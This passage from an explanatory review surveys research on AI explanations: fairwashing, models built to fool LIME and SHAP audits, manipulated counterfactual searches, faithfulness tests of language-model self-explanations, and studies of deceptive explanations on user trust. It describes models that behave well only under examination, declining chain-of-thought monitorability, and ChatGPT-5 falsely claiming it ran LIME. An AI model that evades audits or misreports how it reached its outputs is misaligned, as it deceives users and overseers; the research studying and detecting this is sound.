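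In 25 of the 100 comparisons, the restricted search needed fewer changes than the unrestricted one, despite having fewer options. The program stops at the first counterfactual it finds, which is often not the best, and a restriction can keep it from making pointless changes. An auditor who looked for cherry-picking by checking for worse explanations would therefore often have been misled. Changing the search seed made more difference than changing the model seed, and switching to another version of DiCE made more difference still.

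These comparisons concern the quality of the explanations, but an auditor could also look at their content. If none of a bank's thousand letters mentioned sex, the bank probably chose to leave it out of them. But the bank could reply that it leaves out anything applicants can't change.

The same difficulty makes it hard to find out how often providers cherry-pick. If selected explanations look like ordinary ones, few known cases could mean either that most providers are honest or that nobody can identify the dishonest ones. Hinns and colleagues therefore have more confidence in prevention than in detection. They want industries such as banking to agree on methods and ranking rules, and they suggest that providers declare their seeds in advance.

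### Fairwashing with a substitute model

The deliberate deceptions have a longer history. In *Fairwashing*, which introduced the term to this field, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that expects an audit or faces complaints from a group of customers about unfair decisions. The company keeps its unfair black box but shows the complainants a simple model that is supposed to describe it.

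To show that this could work, they wrote a program that searched for short lists of if-then rules. The program favored lists that matched the black box's predictions and treated two groups equally. The company could then choose one that suited it from the many lists the program found. The table gives the results for the best lists on the Adult data, where the groups were men and women, and on ProPublica's records of offenders in Florida, where the groups were defined by race. The gap is the difference in how often the two groups received a given prediction.

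| Data | Gap in the black box | Gap in the rule list | Cases on which the two agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 13 percentage points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| ProPublica | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The rule lists also appeared less dependent on the sensitive characteristics than the black boxes did when tested with an automated auditing tool. In the Adult data, being male was the second most important input to the black box and the least important to the rule list.

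The ProPublica result looks less impressive once complainants can check it. The rule list was wrong about one person in four, so many complainants could have refuted it by applying it to their own case. A company that gives each person a separate explanation avoids this problem, because each explanation has to match only one decision. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women in the Adult data who had received the unfavourable prediction from the black box. For each woman, the program found rules that gave her the same prediction but showed no gap between men and women among the people most similar to her. This is expected from the bouncer problem, since a single decision rules out very few models.

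The rule lists tended to fit people outside the complaining group slightly less well, which might have given outsiders a way to catch the company. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations could also justify later unfair decisions about new people, and could transfer from one black box to another. They concluded that fairwashing would be difficult to detect in practice, and proposed measuring the risk of it instead, by calculating how much the gap between groups varies among all the simple models that imitate a black box well. If the gap is similar in all of these models, a company can do little fairwashing by choosing among them.

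### Models that behave well only under examination

An auditor who can run the bank's model and compute the explanations independently is still vulnerable to such tricks. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a provider can build a model that makes the auditor's own software produce misleading explanations.

LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on invented cases. Many of these cases combine characteristics that rarely occur together in real people, so a model can learn to recognise them. It can then discriminate against real people while giving harmless answers on the invented cases. LIME and SHAP do their calculations correctly, but they use answers that don't reflect how the model treats real people.

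Slack and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data, the German Credit data and a dataset on crime in American communities. Their models decided real cases purely by race, or purely by sex in the credit data. They report that neither LIME nor SHAP identified the sensitive characteristic as important in any of the test cases. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment on the COMPAS data in which LIME attributed the model's decisions to a made-up input unrelated to race 100% of the time.

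A bank that writes its own letters doesn't need such a model, since it can choose a convenient explanation. The attack matters where a regulator or customer can query the model and runs LIME or SHAP to look for discrimination. It shows that a clean result from these methods doesn't show that a model is fair if its maker had a reason to cheat. However, anyone who counted the real decisions by race would easily see discrimination this crude, so the experiment also supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to test the decisions directly. They add that reviewing the source code could in principle reveal some attacks of this kind.

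### Counterfactuals that cost one group less

Slack and colleagues extended the attack to counterfactuals in 2021. Many programs find a counterfactual by starting from the person's real data and repeatedly making small changes that bring it closer to the goal. The counterfactual they find this way may not be the best one, and a slightly different starting point can lead to a different result.

The researchers trained models to take advantage of this. When an auditor ran the search on the real data, both groups appeared to need changes of about the same size to get a better decision. But the provider knew of a small alteration it could make to the favoured group's data before the search. With that alteration, the search found counterfactuals that were much easier to achieve. The table shows the average size of the changes needed, using the data on American communities.

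| Search method | Disfavoured group | Favoured group | Favoured group after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method of Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| The same method with a preference for fewer changes | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| A search guided by typical cases | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

With the first method, the favoured group's path to a better decision became 20 times shorter. The manipulated models' accuracy was within one percentage point of that of ordinary models, so it would not have revealed the manipulation. With DiCE, the groups already differed by about 7 before the alteration, and an auditor might have noticed that difference.

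The attack depends on the search sometimes missing the nearest counterfactual. A program guaranteed to find the nearest one would have found the easy counterfactuals without any change to the data. The provider also has to tamper with people's data before explaining the decisions about them, which someone could discover by comparing the altered data with the original records.

### Picking out the correct explanation

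The attack on LIME and SHAP works because those methods rely on invented cases. Rawal and colleagues developed AXE, a measure of explanation quality that uses only real cases. It is based on the idea that the inputs an explanation marks as important should help people predict the model's decisions.

Suppose a bank decides loans purely by postcode but tells an applicant that her income decided the outcome. To score this explanation, AXE takes the people in the bank's records whose incomes are closest to hers and predicts her outcome from theirs. Some of them got a loan and some didn't, so the prediction is little better than a guess. An explanation that named postcode would do much better, because everybody with her postcode got the same decision. AXE repeats this for every person in the data and reports how often the predictions match the model's decisions. When an explanation names several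 important inputs, AXE uses people who are similar in all of them.

To test AXE, Rawal and colleagues recreated the attack by Slack and colleagues with ten manipulated models on the same three datasets. For each model, they compared explanations that named the characteristic the model actually used, either race or sex, with explanations that named the decoy inputs meant to hide it. AXE ranked the correct explanation higher for all ten models, with scores between 0.955 and 1 for the correct explanations and between 0.68 and 0.765 for the decoys.

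Two older measures did much worse. They alter the inputs that an explanation identifies as important or unimportant and record how far the model's output moves, so a model that recognises invented cases can distort their results too. One failed for three of the ten models and the other for seven. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) repeats the results, with identical figures, in a discussion of models that make similar predictions by different means. The two papers therefore count as one successful test.

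The test was also fairly easy. The researchers wrote the competing explanations themselves, and each manipulated model based its real decisions on a single characteristic. Most real models combine many inputs, so no single input predicts their decisions as well. AXE also measures whether an input predicts a model's decisions, which can differ from whether the model uses that input. If everyone with postcode 0 belonged to one ethnic group and everyone else to another, an explanation naming postcode would score the same as one naming ethnicity, whichever the model used.

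In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) regard this kind of problem as permanent. Certifying that a model reasons fairly requires knowing how it would have treated the same people if they had belonged to another group. They argue that records of decisions can't settle this without assumptions about how group membership affects people's other characteristics, and that post-hoc methods therefore can't certify fair reasoning. AXE doesn't refute their argument, because exposing one kind of cheating is a much smaller task than certifying that a model is fair.

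AXE requires less access than many audits. The auditor doesn't have to see the code or run new cases through the model, but does need many people's real inputs, the model's decision on each person, and the explanations. A regulator could demand these from a bank, and a large group of customers might assemble some of them, but an applicant with only one letter could not use the measure. The records must also include the characteristic that the bank is hiding, or the auditor will have no correct explanation to compare with the bank's. The auditor has to know that the decisions in the records came from the model the bank actually uses, which cryptographic proofs might guarantee.

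## Measurements of whether language models' self-explanations predict their behaviour

LIME and SHAP are separate from the model they explain, so an auditor with access to the model can rerun them and check the numbers. A language model's explanation of itself comes with no such calculation to check. If a bank's language model both assesses loan applications and writes the refusal letters, an applicant who suspects it of marking her down for her neighbourhood gets her explanation from that same model. Its training text includes many sensible reasons for refusing loans, so it could write a convincing letter whatever the real reason was.

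Researchers who can query a model can test its explanation by changing the question and seeing whether the model behaves as the explanation implies, instead of relying on how convincing it sounds.

### Tests that planted a hint

In the best-known early tests, researchers planted a hint that pushed the model towards a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, then checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, and Anthropic published a similar study of reasoning models in 2025. If the model switches to B because of the remark but gives only other reasons, its explanation has left out something that changed the answer. The advantage of this method is that the researchers know one real cause of the answer, because they planted it.

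These tests work only when the hint changes the model's answer. If a hint changes an older model's answers to 300 of 1,000 questions, researchers have 300 explanations to check. If it changes only five of a newer model's answers, they have almost nothing to check, because leaving out a hint that the model ignored doesn't make an explanation inaccurate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem and notes that it also affects tests based on finding mistakes in a model's reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. A model whose answers rarely change in response to hints may still explain its ordinary decisions badly.

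Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers is also becoming less useful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) finds that better pretraining improves models' ability to reason without writing down the steps.

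### Predicting the model's next answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues propose a test based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. Researchers call this property simulatability. The test doesn't depend on tricking the model.

The test has four steps:

1. A model reads a description, such as a patient's symptoms, gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it.
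2. The researchers pick a second description that differs slightly from the first.
3. A different language model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer the second question. It guesses once knowing only the first question and answer, and once with the explanation as well.
4. The first model answers the second question, which shows whether each guess was right.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, responses to a bank's marketing, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models served as predictors, and the results are averages over these predictors.

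Earlier tests often created the second question by inserting random words into the first or having a language model rewrite it. This could produce nonsense, such as a patient in her thirties who had gone through the menopause after 40. Except in the moral dilemmas, Mayne and colleagues used pairs of real records that differed in at most two facts. Such pairs also make it harder for a false reason to pass the test. If poor applicants mostly live in neighbourhoods that a bank marks down, "low income" would predict many of the bank's refusals even if the bank ignored income. But it would fail to predict the bank's decisions on two applicants from the same neighbourhood with different incomes.

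The raw result is the predictors' accuracy with explanations minus their accuracy without them. To compare models fairly, Mayne and colleagues divide this by the largest improvement that was possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is about 0.27. The explanations have removed a net 27% of the wrong predictions. An NSG of 1 means the predictors were always right after reading the explanations, zero means the explanations did not change their accuracy, and a negative value means the explanations lowered it.

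Explanations by Claude Opus 4.5 and by the small model Qwen 3 4B both raised predictors' accuracy by about 7.4 percentage points. But without explanations, the predictors were right about Claude 74% of the time and about Qwen 69% of the time, so there were fewer errors to correct for Claude. Dividing each gain by the initial error rate gives an NSG of 28% for Claude and 24% for Qwen.

Every model's explanations helped predict its behaviour, with NSG ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows six of the 18 models. Its last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

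| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

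Very small models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not reliably better. Letting a model reason for longer also made little difference. With the Qwen models, the short explanation written for the user helped the predictors more than the model's reasoning, which was about five times as long. An applicant who gets only the letter may therefore miss little by not seeing that reasoning.

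A perfect score was impossible because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A predictor that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between Qwen's actual score and 100%, but only about a seventh of the gap for Gemma 3 27B. The rest comes from explanations that lacked the right information and predictors that made poor use of the explanations.

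### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

These results show that the explanations were informative, but not that they were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's system that highlighted punctuation whenever its answer was wrong would also have helped its users, although none of its explanations were true.

Without explanations, the predictors expected the model to change its answer too often. When it gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a different one between 17% and 39% of the time. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the predictors being more inclined to stick with an answer after reading reasons for it. Any competent defence of the answer might have that effect, even one the model did not write.

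To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one that a model from a different family had given for the same answer. They then measured NSG again for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
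| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of this knowledge could come from the private reasoning they write before answering, but the Gemma models write none and still had a small advantage. This counts against Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that a model explains itself without access to information about how it reached its answer.

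In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in her thirties would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation gave most weight to her having joined less than three years earlier, while Claude's stressed her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. The second record described a woman with a higher degree who had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

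But in the table, explanations by another model that saw only the question and the answer helped predictors about nine-tenths as much as the model's own explanations did. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasonable guesses about why a model would give that answer. Such guesses work because these models tend to weigh evidence in similar ways. This result is less reassuring for someone who suspects that a model had an unusual or improper reason, since a reasonable guess would leave it out.

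### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, and in about 7% for the leading models. The label is slightly too harsh, because the definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

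Others are hard to excuse. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can either continue ahead into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. Each group includes two doctors and an executive. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a principle against taking action that harms others.

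The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. Both models chose to swerve, although the principle they had cited ruled this out. Their decisions in the two versions had only one thing in common, which was that the men died. Each model answered each version only once, so this can't prove that sex decided the outcome, but a reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong answer.

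A second example, closer to a loan decision, used American census data from 1994. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female manager who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation called her occupation the most important factor and mentioned neither her race nor her marital status. When the researchers gave it the record of a Black, divorced woman with the same job, hours and education, it predicted that she did not earn more than $50,000. Readers can't tell from this example whether race, marital status or both changed the prediction, but the explanation gave them no reason to expect that either would.

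Mayne and colleagues found no general pattern of this kind in the income data. Highly misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. In the cancer data, they were 83% more common when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use complicated evidence, and aren't systematically covering up social bias.

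That conclusion is reasonable for the medical and income questions. Self-explanations did much worse on the moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Explanations by Gemma 3 12B made predictions about its moral choices worse, with an NSG of −30.4%. In a separate test on questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, Qwen 3 32B reached 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B reached 2.9%. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the subject may not fully explain the gap. Still, self-explanations have so far done worst on the kind of behaviour that an applicant who suspects discrimination is asking about.

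A model's stated confidence gives some indication of how well its explanation predicts its behaviour. The researchers asked each model to rate its confidence as low, medium or high. Explanations by Claude Opus 4.5 raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points when its confidence was high and by 8.9 points when it was medium, and the other commercial models showed the same pattern. Across all the models, though, answers given with high confidence were no more likely to be correct about the patient or employee.

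### People gain less than AI predictors

All the predictors in these experiments were language models, and people may not benefit from explanations as much. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question that needed some general knowledge, along with GPT-4's answer, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

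| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The improvement in accuracy is about 14 extra correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. NSG would be about 5% by Mayne and colleagues' formula. Confidence rose much more than accuracy. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the questions a second time, but the volunteers clearly felt they understood GPT-4 much better than their predictions showed.

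The volunteers' written comments suggest that explanations helped more when they contained a fact that applied directly to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and the follow-up question was how many American pupils are guaranteed lunch at school. Explanations helped less when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't covered, and sometimes they misled volunteers. One volunteer read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that it would judge police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that was persuasive but didn't determine the next answer, and say that volunteers in such cases could abandon a correct prediction for a wrong one.

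Hong and Roth also gave the task to two AI judges, using explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. The explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. On questions that people had also answered, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. AI judges were therefore poor substitutes for people in this experiment, which is a reason to doubt that the gains Mayne and colleagues measured would carry over to human readers.

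The comparison isn't conclusive. GPT-4 is much older than most of the models that Mayne and colleagues tested, the GPT-4 study was small, and its questions were about general knowledge, so predicting an answer also required guessing which facts GPT-4 knows. An experiment with current models, realistic records and more people would be more conclusive. It would also have to measure whether people act on their extra confidence, which separate research on trust and reliance examines.

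### Self-explanations compared with post-hoc methods

Researchers can also explain a language model's answers with post-hoc methods. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with self-explanations on the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. A shop might need to know whether its entry for a Nikon D850 matches a supplier's entry for a Nikon D750.

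Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Each model decided whether records matched, scored how much each field had counted towards its decision, and proposed a change that would reverse the decision. The researchers checked the scores by deleting the highest-scored fields first and measuring the model's performance. If the scores are right, performance should fall quickly, so a low result is good. They checked each proposed change by making it and asking the model to decide again.

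| Results for whole fields | Self-explanations | Post-hoc and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the importance scores (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Proposed changes that reversed the decision | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

So between a fifth and more than a third of the models' claims about what would change their own decisions were false.

The test favours the post-hoc methods. One of them, CERTA, copies values from another record into the one it is explaining until the model's decision changes. Its counterfactual has therefore already worked before CERTA reports it, and CERTA scored 100% on every dataset. A model that explains itself has to produce a working counterfactual without testing it. This reasonably explains why post-hoc methods are more reliable, but their advantage comes from querying the model many times, which takes far more computation and which a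 recipient usually can't do.

The self-explanations were also unstable. When the researchers reworded the request, the models often ranked the fields of the same records quite differently. With two of the three ways of asking, Claude's scores were much less faithful when its decision was wrong than when it was right. This matters because people are most likely to need an explanation when a decision is wrong. The other two models and the post-hoc methods showed little difference between right and wrong decisions.

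Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had arrived at their scores, and collected 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME and quoted the method's weighting formula, but it hadn't run LIME. In several replies it described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders" or as the product of a rule of thumb. Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and made clear that it hadn't run the full method. Llama gave various incompatible accounts. A user who knew something about explanation methods might find ChatGPT-5's reply the most convincing, because it cited a recognised procedure and the right mathematics.

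Self-explanations can still be useful. Teofili and colleagues' hybrid method, ELLMER, asks the model in several ways which fields mattered, then runs a post-hoc method on the fields the model names most often to establish which ones did. Its explanations were nearly as good as those of the full post-hoc methods, and it used between a tenth and a hundredth as much text from the model. This fits the results of Mayne and colleagues, whose predictors also got useful but unreliable information from self-explanations.

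### What an average is worth to one reader

On average, predictors did better when they had the models' self-explanations, so the explanations contain some information about the models' behaviour. Because Mayne and colleagues have published their data and code, other researchers can repeat the test, so trust in this average result can be warranted.

An average rate doesn't show whether a particular explanation is misleading. If 7% of a model's explanations are highly misleading, a bank that sends 1,000 letters, each with one explanation, would send about 70 such explanations, and the wording wouldn't show which ones they were. Mayne and colleagues found the misleading cases by asking the model a second question and comparing its answer with the explanation, which the bank's applicants can't do.

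The figures may not apply to her bank. Mayne and colleagues tested the models in a setting that gave them no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they say it is an open question how this relates to a setting where a model tries to hide its reasoning. They also note that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. A bank can instruct its model never to mention neighbourhoods, or choose among several drafts of a letter, and an NSG measured without such interference would not reveal it. Even an honest bank would need to repeat the measurement on its own model, instructions and applicants, because the results varied so much from one subject to another.

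Someone using a chatbot can test its behaviour more easily than the applicant can. If the chatbot recommends one job candidate over another and cites experience, the user can start a new conversation, swap the names or the ages, and see whether the recommendation changes. Because the model's answers vary, the user should repeat each version several times before drawing a conclusion. This takes a few minutes and tests the model's behaviour directly, whatever explanation it gave.

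## Experiments on how explanations change users' trust

A chatbot user can test the model by asking again with the names swapped, but a loan applicant has only the bank's letter to help them decide how much to trust it. Researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to explanations. Some test whether explanations make people trust a system more, while others test whether explanations help people tell when a system deserves their trust, which is a harder standard to meet.

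### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask participants to rate statements such as "I trust the autonomous system" on a five- or seven-point scale. These ratings can be unreliable. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) measured people's trust in the same system with both a single statement and a longer questionnaire. The two results differed by at least two points out of ten for 27 of 131 people, and Winikoff excluded these people from the analysis.

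Researchers can also measure behaviour by showing participants a question and the AI's answer, then counting how often their final answers follow the AI's. Trust ratings don't always match behaviour. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave three groups different information alongside an AI's answers to logic questions. The groups' trust ratings didn't differ significantly, but one group got 72.5% of the questions right and another 47%. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical empirical study on black-box explanations in AI*, tested explanations on a representative panel of consumers and likewise argues for measuring behaviour as well as opinions.

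Following the AI more often is an improvement only if the AI is right. The most informative experiments therefore fix in advance which of the AI's answers are wrong, and count separately how often people accept right and wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is called over-reliance. Suppose an AI is right half the time, and an explanation raises people's acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and of wrong answers from 50% to 65%. People trust the AI more, but they still judge only 55% of its answers correctly. The extra trust is unwarranted because the explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers as much as right ones.

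### Whether explanations raise trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies from 2017 to 2024. They found an average correlation between explainability and trust of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this moderate in their summary, but it is weak by the scale they cite. In an experiment where half the people got an explanation, a correlation of this size would mean that a person who got one reported more trust than a person who didn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

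About 78% of the variation in the studies' results reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Given the variation Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new setting would usually fall between zero and 0.37.

The average is also weak evidence about whether explanations cause trust. In a survey that asks people how well a system explains itself and how much they trust it, people who like the system will tend to rate it highly on both. Atf and Lewis don't separate such surveys from experiments that gave explanations to only some people.

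Individual experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), adding an explanation raised total scores on a trust questionnaire, whether the explanation took the form of rules, a picture or ordinary language. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, found no clear effect. They showed 750 healthy people a three-minute video of a medical chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer disease that also causes head pain. The chatbot gave one of three explanations or none:

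- It named the symptoms that had counted most.
- It said that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received this diagnosis.
- It said which symptom would have had to be absent for it to suggest something else.

The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for either disease. The p-value was 0.09 for temporal arteritis and 0.65 for migraine. Woodcock and colleagues suggest that explanations matter more when people know little about a disease. Each combination of disease and explanation had only about 94 participants, so the study could have missed a small effect.

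Winikoff's experiment shows that even faithful explanations can lower trust. It used stories about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, whose software chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. The explanations were faithful because another program generated them from the beliefs, goals and preferences behind each choice. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, which covered only why the system had done one thing instead of another, and a third received none.

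After exclusions, 104 people remained. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six stories, people who read the full explanation were less likely than those who read none to believe the system had done the right thing. Winikoff regards the systems as trustworthy, so these explanations made people doubt good decisions. Winikoff suspects the full explanations were too long or complicated.

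A company that adds explanations to its service can therefore expect a small rise in trust on average, but may get none.

### A biased model that law students trusted

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could make people trust a model they would reject if they saw how it worked. The model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The data covered about 32,000 defendants in American state courts, with 37 facts about each.

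The researchers first asked 47 law students which of these facts a bail model should use and which it should ignore. The students most often rejected race and gender. They most often wanted the model to consider earlier jail time and earlier failures to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students most wanted it to consider. The model was simple enough to print as a list of if-then rules, so the researchers could check whether people who saw the real model would distrust it.

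They also produced three explanations, each a different list of rules that closely imitated the model's predictions. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model itself or one of the explanations, and asked the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Earlier jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who would deploy it |
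|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Students who saw the third explanation were nearly ten times as likely to trust the model as students who saw the model itself. That explanation omitted race and gender but still predicted 98.2% of the model's decisions, because other facts about the defendants correlate with race and gender.

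According to their written comments, the students mostly based their decision on whether race and gender appeared in the rules. This was a sensible way to judge the stated reasons, but it could not protect them from being misled when the model's actual reasons were different. Most of those who saw the second or third explanation trusted the model, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

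Each group had only about ten people, and 9.1% is one person in 11. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be chance, but with groups this small the true figure for the third explanation could be nearer 60%.

The experiment didn't include a fair model for comparison. But a fair model could have matched the same rules, so the students' trust would have been unwarranted even if the model had been fair.

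Lakkaraju and Bastani let another six students question the model through an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable rate, but the result makes sense, because these students could ask about race even if nobody volunteered that information. The tool also gave accurate answers, which a provider's own tool might not do.

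### Empty and deceptive explanations

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues studied "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but convey no information. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites this work and older psychological experiments as evidence that even poor explanations can change what people do and believe.

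Empty explanations don't always raise trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared meaningful explanations with random ones, for classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Explanations didn't raise people's stated trust in any of the classifiers, and lowered it for the most accurate one. People distrusted the worst classifier, whose mistakes were obvious, whichever explanation they saw.

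Mistakes are harder to spot in factual claims that people can't easily check. Danry and colleagues asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Some rated news headlines and others rated trivia. After each rating, an AI fact-checker told them whether the statement was true or false, and they could revise their answer. The researchers made half of its verdicts wrong on purpose. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3, an early language model.

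Wrong verdicts without reasons raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points, making the deception over 40% more effective. Deceptive reasons also changed people's minds more than honest reasons did, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

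People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better at resisting the AI's deceptive reasons. Those who said they knew a lot about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when the AI gave a deceptive reason for it. Reasons that wouldn't support the verdict even if true were about a third of a point less persuasive for false headlines. Readers can notice bad logic from the text alone, but to notice a false fact they have to know or look up the truth.

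The trivia results are less reliable. The researchers counted one statement, that an aircraft's black box is black, as true, but flight recorders are bright orange, as the supposedly deceptive explanation said.

The researchers also chose the most relevant and coherent explanations from several that GPT-3 had written. The experiment therefore shows what someone trying to deceive people could achieve, but it is weaker evidence about the explanations a model gives for its own mistakes.

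### Explanations from language models that are wrong

When a chatbot explains an answer, it usually argues that the answer is right rather than describing how it reached that answer. A user may still take a good argument as a sign that the answer is reliable.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and responses from a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. They published their plan for the experiment in advance.

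Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced it on wrong ones. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with no explanation. The contradictions had arisen naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

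Explanations also made people more confident in their answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. This is a drawback when the explanation is wrong, because asking a follow-up question is one of the few ways a user could discover the mistake.

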